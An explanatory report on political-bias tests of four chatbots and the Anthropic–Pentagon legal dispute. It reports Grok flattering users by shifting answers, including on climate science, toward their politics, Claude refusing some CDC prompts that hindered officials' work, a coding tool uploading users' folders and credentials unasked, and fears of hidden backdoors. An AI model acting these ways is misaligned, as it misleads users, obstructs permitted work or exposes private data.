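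A useful test would give each model the same military tasks and count its errors, refusals and overconfident answers. Some experts doubted any of the chatbots would pass. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) describes their frustration with years of industry marketing, which they blamed for persuading the government to use chatbots in high-stakes work.

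## What systematic tests found about the four chatbots' political slant

Researchers, journalists and the AI companies themselves have put thousands of political questions to Grok, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Most tests found that ChatGPT leans left, while Claude and Gemini hedge more often and usually lean left more mildly. Grok's results vary considerably between tests. The main tests used versions of Grok older or newer than 4.20, the version in Musk's posts, so they can't confirm or refute a particular screenshot.

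### Why one forced-choice answer is weak evidence

A forced-choice question allows only a few fixed answers. The comparison about whether Trump is racist used this format, as did an October 2025 prompt from MRC Free Speech America (2025) that began "Answer in one word" and asked which party was more responsible for a government shutdown. The group called its prompts "entirely neutral". The wording may have been neutral, but the format rules out the answer that many chatbots would otherwise give.

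Later researchers usually cite *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) for this criticism. The paper studied the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". The quiz offers four responses, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that had given the quiz to language models used prompts meant to make the model pick one of these responses.

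When Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the quiz without that pressure, four never picked an option. Even the model that picked most often failed to do so about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 of these non-answers, 63 percent gave arguments for both sides, and only 6 percent were outright refusals.

The researchers then added pressure in steps, ending with a prompt in which the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die unless the model chose an answer. Two versions of GPT-4 still almost never chose one. Llama 2 did when simply told to, but stopped answering once the prompt included threats. A one-word answer to a political question therefore partly reflects how a model responds to pressure.

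Small changes in wording also affected the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers flipped in this way on 23 of the 62 statements. Its overall position on the quiz shifted between two wordings by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

But GPT-3.5 and the other model in that experiment stayed in the left-wing, socially libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. A long questionnaire can evidently reveal a fairly stable political direction even when the individual answers are unreliable, which is a good reason to trust even a flawed questionnaire over a striking screenshot of a single answer.

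Newer models give contradictory answers less often than older ones. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked versions of Claude, Gemini and Mistral to score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. Consecutive scores from the same chatbot for the same action had opposite signs less than 1 percent of the time for Claude and almost 4 percent for Gemini.

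Vasilyev also found two changes that an ordinary user would probably miss, because the chat window showed little or no sign of them. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later knowledge cutoff than usual, and its scores shifted on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor. Someone comparing screenshots from different days could easily mistake such a change for a difference in politics.

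Researchers also have to decide how to score a chatbot that won't take a side. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) imagines three chatbots scored from 0 to 10 on abortion. One refuses every question, one always gives a balanced view, and one agrees with whoever is asking, liberal or conservative. If refusals count as 5, all three can average 5.

The choice of test can also change the result. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, according to Timoneda, but argued that a single left–right score is not enough. Timoneda also cites research by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires, but their votes on 48 real Swiss referendums resembled those of moderates. A model's answers can favor a broad progressive principle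 but oppose a particular law based on it.

### The Washington Post test

The Washington Post's June 2026 test bears most directly on Musk's comparisons, because the newspaper asked recent versions of all four chatbots the same questions. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, took the questions from an earlier study by researchers at Dartmouth College and Stanford University. The questions covered topics such as the death penalty, taxes on the wealthy and the electoral college.

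Each model had to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter then marked whether the answer included a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. To check for chance variation, the Post asked every question five times and used an OpenAI model to sort the answers. That model agreed with the reporter in 98 percent of cases, and the share of answers in each category stayed fairly stable.

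Besides these four chatbots, the Post tested the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab. According to a later replication, there were 180 labels for the six chatbots, which makes 30 questions each. This fits the Post's figure of 3 percent for ChatGPT's single right-only answer.

The shares in the table come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the chatbot versions come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The question counts in brackets are calculated from the shares.

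| Chatbot | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 80% (24) | 3% (1) | 17% (5) |
| Claude (Opus 4.8) | 43% (13) | 0% (0) | 57% (17) |
| Grok (4.3) | 40% (12) | 33% (10) | 27% (8) |
| Gemini (3.1 Pro) | 7% (2) | 0% (0) | 93% (28) |

People arguing over "woke AI" often confuse three properties. *Direction* is which side's arguments a chatbot gives more often across many questions. *Balance* is whether a single answer includes both sides. *Directness* is whether an answer commits to a position. A chatbot can do well on one and badly on another.

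ChatGPT was far to the left, and Claude never gave a right-only answer, which supports part of Musk's complaint about his competitors. Grok gave only two more left-only answers than right-only ones, which is weak evidence that it leans left. Gemini's difference was also two.

Gemini reached that result by nearly always giving both sides, while Grok usually gave one side and varied which one. Mediaite called both chatbots "by far the most balanced", which is true of Grok's answers taken together but not individually. Someone who asked Grok a single question had about a 73 percent chance of getting only one side.

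ChatGPT was the most direct of the four, giving one-sided answers to 25 questions, compared with Grok's 22. Musk described Grok as the only chatbot that doesn't equivocate, but ChatGPT equivocated less, at least in these later versions.

Google said it couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers Gemini gave in the test, and OpenAI said the same of the findings about ChatGPT. Anthropic argued that the test did not reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room to add context. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, did not respond.

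The Post used the developer API and its own short system prompt, so Grok probably answered without the instructions xAI gives it in the consumer app. The 2025 New York Times test had shown that such instructions could change Grok's answers substantially.

The Decoder noted that Grok gave only the right-leaning position on transgender rights, in line with Musk's public views, and took this as a sign that someone had deliberately adjusted Grok on certain topics. xAI's record makes that plausible, but a match on one topic is weak evidence because Grok also gave only the right-leaning position on nine other questions.

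### What a choice of screenshots could show

The Post's results show how misleading a selection of genuine screenshots could be. Grok gave only the right-leaning side on ten questions, ChatGPT on one, and Claude and Gemini on none. Grok was therefore the only one of the four to do so on at least nine questions. Anyone who posted those nine comparisons would seem to have overwhelming proof that Grok alone had escaped left-wing bias.

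A critic of Musk could use screenshots from the same test to make the opposite case, with Grok looking like the "woke" chatbot and Gemini like the fair one. Grok gave left-only answers to 12 questions and Gemini to two, so on at least ten questions Grok's answer gave only the left's arguments while Gemini's gave both sides.

Choosing the questions at random would make either trick difficult. The chance that three randomly chosen questions would all show Grok giving only right-leaning arguments is

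$$\frac{10}{30}\times\frac{9}{29}\times\frac{8}{28}\approx 0.03,$$

or about 3 percent. For three left-only answers it is about 5 percent. But someone who looks at the answers first can find three of either kind every time. It is unknown how many questions Musk, or the people whose comparisons he shared, tried before posting.

### The effect of the 30-word limit

The Post's own choices also affected its results. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, reran the test on ChatGPT and Claude with the Post's prompt and got similar results, then removed the test's restrictions one at a time. The table shows how the share of left-only answers fell from the Post's figures.

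| Conditions | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's test | 80% | 43% |
| No 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt, live disputes only | 16% | 0% |

A question was a "live dispute" if at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The essay's percentages imply that 19 of the 30 questions met both thresholds.

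One question that did not pass was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The Post counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, though most Republicans would reject it. Gemini was the only chatbot to offer an argument for conquest, so Grok's answer must have counted as left-only. Without that question, Grok would have had 11 left-only answers and 10 right-only.

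The Post's instruction "Do not give the essay a title" also seems to have encouraged one-sided answers, perhaps because the word "essay" suggests arguing a case, although the differences were within the margin of error.

These results support Anthropic's objection, since Claude gave both sides on every live dispute when it had room to do so. They are much weaker evidence that ChatGPT is even-handed, because a stricter scoring of its answers to the live disputes still put 67 percent at least somewhat left of centre, though only 11 percent were solidly left. The same scoring rated 81 percent of Claude's answers even-handed and 16 percent centre-left.

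Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic did this scoring, which is a possible conflict of interest, although the essay also reports checks by hand. A bigger limitation here is that the essay did not rerun Grok or Gemini. Grok's right-only answers might also have disappeared with more room to respond.

A commenter under the essay raised a deeper problem with counting arguments. A chatbot could score perfectly on balance by mentioning both sides every time, yet still choose the left-wing policy whenever a user asked it to decide.

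Vasilyev's scores suggest this worry is justified for Claude and Gemini. When they had to score presidential actions, every version of both chatbots rated Barack Obama's and Joe Biden's actions positively on average and those of both Trump administrations negatively. Across the chatbots, Obama's actions averaged +2.65 and those of Trump's second term averaged −2.95.

A conservative could reasonably call that a hidden lean. But the prompt was about long-term effects on the country, and an honest judge could score the two parties differently on that. Vasilyev had also used Claude to help select the actions. The scores do at least show that a chatbot that usually hedges may give a firm verdict when a prompt requires one.

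### Ratings by 10,000 Americans

In the Dartmouth and Stanford study that supplied the Post's questions, ordinary people judged the answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings by 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 models without knowing which model had written them. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

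Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw the strongest left-leaning slant in OpenAI's models. It was about four times as strong as the slant they saw in Google's models, which were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Supporters of both parties saw the second-strongest left-leaning slant in xAI's models.

The study came out in May 2025, before xAI rewrote Grok's instructions that July, so it supports Musk's claim that Grok started out with a left-wing slant. Together with the Times analysis and the Post's nearly even split a year later, it suggests that xAI moved Grok to the right, from well left of centre to near the middle on average. The three tests used different methods, so this is only a rough picture.

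When the Stanford researchers told models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less biased and higher in quality, and trusted them more. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, told the Post that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's views.

The neutral answers tended to contain words like "complex", "balance" and "sides". Gemini had also answered "complex" to the question about stolen land, an answer Musk had dismissed as "weak sauce". Most people in the study apparently preferred such answers to the kind Musk was promoting.

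Hall acknowledged that people's impressions are an imperfect measure, since an answer can seem neutral and be wrong, or seem slanted and be correct. Neutrality also tends to favour the status quo, and he called it "not a panacea".

All four companies also have a problem with accuracy, which is separate from slant because a chatbot can be balanced about a candidate and still get the date of the vote wrong. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked the four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 percent of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

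### When a chatbot declines to take a side

Valerie Wirtschafter counted hedging as a result in her tests at the Brookings Institution. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that the testers gave seven chatbots the Political Compass and a shorter quiz from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. When a chatbot did not choose an answer, the testers told it up to five times to pick one of the options. Most did so after one or two reminders.

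Gemini consistently refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly refused. Defense One quotes one of Claude's refusals, which ended, "This is a firm boundary." Sonnet 4, the predecessor to Sonnet 4.5, had answered readily. Anthropic had evidently changed how Claude handled such questions months before Trump called the company "radical left".

Grok answered both quizzes, with contradictory results. It had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass compared with earlier tests, but the Pew quiz placed it on the left as an "establishment liberal". A tester who used only one quiz could have reached either conclusion, depending on which quiz they chose.

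The testers asked each question three times and used the most common response. They noted that this hides inconsistency, which may be a sign that a chatbot has no stable political view.

### The companies' own measurements

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used pairs of requests from opposing political positions and compared the help each side received. An even-handed chatbot asked to argue for and then against the same policy would put equal effort into both. eWeek's *Anthropic* reports that the test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics.

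Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness and Grok 4 scored 96 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 95 percent, GPT-5 scored 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66 percent. Anthropic designed the test and had also trained Claude to be even-handed, so Claude's good score is not surprising. The test is more believable because Anthropic published a result that put Grok slightly ahead of Claude.

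A Claude model graded the answers. Anthropic compared it with a GPT-5 grader, and *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* gives examples where the two disagreed. The Claude grader was stricter when a chatbot had helped both sides but given one side a more persuasive or better supported answer.

Claude also rarely refused in this test, Fortune (2025) reported. This can be consistent with the different Brookings results for the same model, Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic's prompts were for help with political arguments, while the quizzes were about the chatbot's own opinions. Claude would argue for either side but would not say which it supported. Users may find that useful for understanding a debate, but those who want a verdict will find it evasive.

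Grok 4 scored 96 percent on a competitor's test, but xAI's own paired-question test had found at least some bias in more than a third of the pairs. The two graders probably had different standards, which is why percentages from different companies should not be ranked together.

OpenAI published a test a month before Anthropic. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* describes about 500 questions, with five versions of each topic, from an emotionally charged conservative framing to an emotionally charged liberal one. OpenAI varied the framing to test whether the user's tone slants the answer. It found about 30 percent less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models, and moderate bias in response to charged prompts, particularly left-leaning ones.

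OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* is also the source of the 0.01 percent figure that OpenAI gave Fox. That figure is so far below the Post's 80 percent partly because it covers all of ChatGPT's responses, not just the political ones. OpenAI argued, much as Röttger and colleagues had, that multiple-choice quizzes don't reflect how people use chatbots. But Brookings pointed out that OpenAI had given outsiders no way to reproduce its results.

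### Tests that place Grok on the right

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models and found that only Grok had an average to the right of zero. The models were given 20 role-playing scenarios, such as a city's decision to protect illegal immigrants from deportation or a dispute over a higher minimum wage. Each scenario had four stages that put growing pressure on the model to choose.

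Three models then scored each response for ten values, such as egalitarianism and tradition. Two of these judges, Grok 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also among the eight models tested. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge the possible conflict of interest for Claude, though the three judges agreed closely. The researchers combined the scores into a scale from −100 for completely right-wing to +100 for completely left-wing. ChatGPT averaged about 29, Gemini 28 and Claude 25. Grok 4.1 averaged −7.81, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the result was not statistically different from zero. Other averages for Grok in the paper are as low as −22.7.

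The scale counts "moral certainty" as a right-wing trait and "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing one. Grok had by far the highest score for moral certainty, 17.87 out of 20 compared with Claude's 10.04. Part of the apparent political difference is therefore a difference in how firmly the models worded their answers, which is a problem when using the scale to assess Musk's claim.

The paper's averages for each trait give Grok an overall score of −17.84 and Claude 27.59. Without the two traits, Grok would score about −10 and Claude about 21. Grok would still be on the right, but the gap between the two would shrink by roughly a third.

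As a check, the researchers wrote a deliberately balanced response. The scoring models gave it an average of 15.5, so zero on this scale isn't neutral. If 15.5 is the true centre, Claude was about nine points to its left and Grok was more than 20 points to its right.

Such errors are a risk whenever researchers use language models as judges. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified only 19 percent of far-left content and 2 percent of far-right content. The Post's hand scoring was slower but avoided this problem.

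Tests have also found Grok's longer writing to be right-leaning in some respects. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared 1,394 Wikipedia articles about politicians with their counterparts in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI generates with Grok. Four models, including Grok and Claude, rated 39 percent of the Grokipedia articles as biased, compared with about 30 percent of the Wikipedia articles.

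Grokipedia was particularly favourable to politicians on the economic right and less favourable to socially liberal ones, whom Wikipedia favoured. All four judges, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, although Grok found the smallest difference. Their standards varied widely, with Claude rating only 25 percent of all the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87 percent. The judges' agreement that Grokipedia was more biased is more convincing than any of the percentages.

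In July 2025, *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, by the software company Promptfoo, found all four companies' models left of centre, with Grok and Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral. But Grok was the most likely of the four to take extreme positions and to disagree when the others agreed. Extreme answers on both sides can average out near the middle, but they are also easy to share as screenshots, which helps to explain Grok's reputation.

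### Whether the answer depends on who is asking

All the tests so far treat a chatbot's slant as the same for every user. Two studies from 2026 looked at longer conversations, in which a chatbot can pick up the user's politics, and reached nearly opposite conclusions about Grok.

The testing firm Vetto ranked Grok 4.3 first for staying neutral under sustained pressure from users of varied political views. Grok passed 72 percent of the tests on its first try, compared with 57 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 34 percent for GPT-5.5 and 30 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini was the most balanced model in the Post's test but came last in this one, so presenting both sides is evidently a different skill from staying neutral when a user keeps arguing.

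Timoneda's September 2026 audit is the more careful study. Timoneda registered the design in advance and ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemma 4, an open model from Google. The users were scripted and identical except for their politics. Each revealed a view over several messages, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models sorted and scored the responses, and a human coder checked a sample.

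An answer counted as a refusal if the chatbot described the debate without giving a view of its own. On abortion, 7 percent of GPT-5.5's answers were refusals, compared with 85 percent of Grok's, 92 percent of Claude's and all of Gemma's. When the user had revealed nothing beforehand, Grok took no position 98 percent of the time.

On one of the most divisive questions in American politics, Grok 4.3 nearly always equivocated when it had no information about the user, and ChatGPT nearly always answered. This is hard to reconcile with Musk's description of Grok as the chatbot that doesn't equivocate.

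The refusals did not treat everyone alike:

- **Claude** gave a view to strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time, and to everyone else about 3 percent of the time. Some of the conservatives got a liberal answer and some a conservative one.
- **ChatGPT** answered almost everyone and moved towards the user. On a scale from 0, for banning abortion in all cases, to 10, for allowing it in all cases, its answers averaged 8.40 for strong liberals and 4.82 for strong conservatives.
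- **Grok**, when it did answer, averaged close to 0 for strong conservatives and about 4 for strong liberals. It agreed with the conservatives and gave the liberals something near the centre.

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they aim for neutrality, but neither fully achieved it here. Claude treated users differently in whether it answered them, which no single user could have noticed. This result also counts against the view that Claude was built to ignore conservatives.

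Answers about climate change can be judged on accuracy as well as political slant. Timoneda scored them up to 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus that humans are causing serious warming. GPT-5.5 and Claude stayed close to 10 with every user. Grok averaged 9.64 with users who had revealed nothing, but 6.78 with strong sceptics. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics called the warming mostly natural. This is a more serious failing than a lean on abortion for a chatbot that Musk calls "truth-seeking", because Grok gave the better-supported answer when it had no indication of the user's views.

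Grok was also the only chatbot whose answers on one subject shifted with the political views a user had revealed on another. If a user had revealed conservative views on abortion, Grok's later answers on gun control became more conservative. A screenshot from a long-standing account may therefore reflect the owner's politics as well as the chatbot's slant.

Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3 in early February 2026, shortly before Musk's posts about Grok 4.20. Grok 3 usually avoided the question until the user pressed a second time, and then it agreed with whichever side the user took. Its answers averaged 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 no longer agreed with liberals. Its answers to them averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how often they had pressed. It still agreed with strong conservatives, scoring 0.83.

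A single model scored these answers, and the February conversations were not part of the registered plan. They also leave out Grok 4.20, which came between the two versions. Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI intended the change, though it matches what Musk had said he wanted. An ordinary bias score would have shown little of the change, because with refusals counted as 5, Grok's average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72.

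## What followed: Musk's reversal on Anthropic, Grok's military use and the court rulings

In May 2026, less than three months after Musk wrote that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization", his company agreed to rent it a data centre. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic announced at a developers' event that it would use "all of the capacity" of Colossus, the Memphis supercomputing site that xAI had built to train Grok. The Star-Telegram, a Texas newspaper, puts the rent at roughly $1.25 billion a month through 2029. One month's rent is more than six times the maximum value of xAI's 2025 Pentagon contract.

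### What Musk was "clearly wrong" about

The deal gave Anthropic computing power and Musk a steady income. Anthropic needed computing power so badly that it had promised $200 billion to Google and more than $100 billion to Amazon for it, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper. DIGITIMES also wrote that Anthropic, which Musk had once insulted, had become his biggest customer, but that selling computing power could hardly be called the success he had imagined when he founded xAI.

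Musk kept joking about Anthropic, his new tenant. Later in May he posted a clip of a chimpanzee using a hammer and nails, captioned "Humans using Mythos as seen by Mythos". Mythos is an Anthropic model known for its skill at finding security flaws in software. Business Today (2026) reports that many users read the post as a jab at Anthropic. But it could almost be a compliment, because the joke makes people look stupid and Mythos look clever.

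On 9 July an X user suggested that Musk could "kill" Anthropic by cutting off its access to Colossus. "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic," Musk replied. "They are obviously currently the leader in AI." He added that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos or Fable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026).

Both of his reasons concern the quality of Anthropic's models. eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* (2026) took him to mean that he had underestimated the company, which fits his words. The Star-Telegram wrote that he had walked back everything he had said about Anthropic over the past year, but the words it quotes don't support that, because they don't mention Western civilisation, white people or "woke" answers. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk admitted he was "clearly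 wrong" about Anthropic* notes that Musk didn't explain what had changed his mind.

Musk conceded that Anthropic was ahead but did not withdraw the political charge. The two positions are compatible, and PJ Media had already taken a similar view.

His concession is harder to reconcile with his company's claim to Fox News in March that the "woke mind virus" had "lobotomized" every major model except Grok. Four months later, Musk thought one of those models was the best in the world. He had a commercial reason to be gracious, since Anthropic was now paying him about $15 billion a year, but he could have promised to keep the computers running without also admitting that a competitor had beaten him.

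### Grok in the Iran war

In June, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a federal court a sworn statement about Grok in an air pollution lawsuit. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, was suing xAI in Mississippi for allegedly running at least 57 gas turbines without the permits or pollution controls that the Clean Air Act requires. The turbines power Colossus 2, a separate data centre from the one Anthropic was renting. The government wanted the court to dismiss the lawsuit on national security grounds.

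Stanley called Grok "a matter of paramount national security". According to The New Republic, he swore that the military had used it in the Iran war to fire "2,000 munitions at 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours".

The figures are probably reliable, because Stanley gave them under oath, but they don't show what Grok did. A language model might propose targets, sort a list analysts had already drawn up, or summarise reports for the people planning the strikes, and these roles carry very different levels of responsibility. The figures also don't show how many of the targets were correct. The New Republic mentions reports that the military may have used AI targeting when it bombed a girls' school in Minab, killing at least 175 people, though it doesn't link that strike to Grok specifically.

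Stanley also had a reason to make Grok sound indispensable, since the government's argument for protecting the turbines depended on that claim. Even if his statement is accurate, it only means that Grok was useful, and the military had used Claude in the same war. The statement doesn't compare Grok with anything, so it doesn't support Katie Miller's view that Grok was clearly the one to choose.

At his meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He added that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Three days later he announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk.

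The government's interest in Anthropic's models continued after that. In April, Anthropic offered Mythos to government partners for defending computer networks, and the National Security Agency began deploying it, according to news reports cited in the same order. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and its 2024 review had found security problems in Grok that Claude did not have.

### Three of the four chatbots on GenAI.mil

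On 31 August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to its GenAI.mil portal, which already offered Gemini. By then 1.7 million of the department's three million staff were using the portal, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'*. The Pentagon's press release recommended ChatGPT for routine work with documents. Its examples for Grok were market research for staff who buy equipment and supply-chain management for logisticians.

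This is mostly office work, and a chatbot's opinion about stolen land is irrelevant to it. The Pentagon had now given its staff three of the four chatbots in Musk's screenshots, including two he had called "weak sauce", but not Claude. TechRadar notes that Google and OpenAI had both agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for "any lawful government purpose", which Anthropic had refused to do.

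An incident in July was more relevant to Grok's fitness for military work than any of the screenshots. Programmers discovered that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, could upload the entire folder they ran it in to xAI's cloud storage. One reported that it had uploaded a password database, private documents and the keys used to log in to other computers. Musk promised that xAI would delete all the uploaded data, and the company disabled the feature and published the tool's code. Willison inspected the code and found remnants of the upload feature, apparently switched off.

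Grok Build is a commercial product, and a classified network shouldn't let any program send files to an outside server. Still, the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as the supplier whose software might do something its users hadn't approved.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued the government in two courts on 9 March. Hegseth had excluded the company under two laws, each with its own route for a challenge (Mayer Brown, 2026). Before a federal district judge in California, Anthropic challenged his designation under section 3252 of the military code, a 2010 law, along with Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company. Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

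The two courts disagreed from the beginning. On 26 March the California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the measures before her. She wrote in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* that punishing Anthropic for drawing public attention to the dispute was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

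The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that Anthropic then filed a second petition as a precaution. The D.C. Circuit combined it with the first.

### How "woke" became evidence

Lin decided most of the case for Anthropic in her final ruling on 27 August. To prove retaliation, a company has to show that the First Amendment protects what it said, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same thing without the speech.

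The only difficult question was motive, and officials' remarks helped answer it. Trump and Hegseth had both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, which could have meant only that the company had bargained hard. Lin concluded that they meant public pressure, because the private negotiations had been polite and both men kept returning in their posts to what the company said and believed. Her examples included Trump's "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and "Leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth's complaint about "corporate virtue-signaling".

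The "woke" remark counted as evidence, but it was not the strongest evidence in the case. Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo giving the Pentagon's reasons for the designation. He listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had raised the risk. This referred directly to Anthropic's speech, so Lin did not have to infer the connection from an insult.

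Lin thought this case was different from a recent one because the hostile language was in the orders themselves. In the earlier case, a higher court had upheld another of Trump's orders despite hostile remarks in a sheet of talking points that went with it.

*Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?*, a March essay on the legal blog Dorf on Law (2026), had anticipated much of this. It argued that words like "WOKE COMPANY" were essentially admissions that the administration was annoyed partly by what Anthropic expresses. But it warned that refusing to take part in something is not automatically speech, so the First Amendment might not help the company if the Pentagon punished it only for refusing a contract term.

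There is good evidence for that alternative. When Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, his condition was that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by Friday, not that it stop talking to reporters. Amodei refused the terms and published his refusal on the same day, so the timing of the punishment can't show whether the refusal or its publication provoked it.

Lin countered that Anthropic's two restrictions had applied for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and nobody recorded a supply-chain concern until after the dispute had reached the newspapers. She also noted that Michael's memo was dated 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth had announced the decision it was supposed to justify. Two days after writing it, and one day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and said, "I think we are very close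 here."

That email makes more sense if the designation was a punishment or a bargaining tactic than if Michael really believed that Anthropic might sabotage American weapons systems.

### Hidden values and the risk of sabotage

Michael's memo also contained something close to a serious version of the "woke AI" complaint. In a passage Lin quotes, he warned that the military would depend on a "black box" that was controlled by a "hostile party" and might have "hidden biases or backdoors". The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model to reflect "its moral and policy judgments".

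Any AI company can train its values into a model in ways that users can't see, and xAI had repeatedly changed Grok's political answers in 2025. The government admitted in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued that Anthropic was different because the Pentagon no longer trusted the company.

Michael had at first also claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. The company gave evidence that it can't, because it has no access to a model once the military installs it. Anthropic can't see what anyone asks the model or change it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test any replacement before use. The government offered nothing to contradict this and dropped the argument.

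Some of the Pentagon's worries had a basis in fact. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the military would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. That understandably alarmed a defence official. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

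In 2025 Claude also declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The case supports the practical concern that a chatbot's safeguards can interfere with officials' work, but nobody suggested that politics had caused the refusals. None of Lin's reasoning concerns Claude's answers to political questions.

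Lin also found that the Pentagon had misapplied the 2010 law, which defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. She read this as covering secret attacks, not a supplier's open refusal of a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped safeguards. Its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth's broad ban on contractors had even less legal basis, since the government conceded that no law authorised it.

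However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order had violated the separation of powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) saw the case as a warning to officials who make flimsy security allegations against companies and attack them on social media.

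### The appeals court sides with the Pentagon

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk covered by the 2018 law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas thought balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, and Hegseth had not exceeded the limits set by the law or the Constitution.

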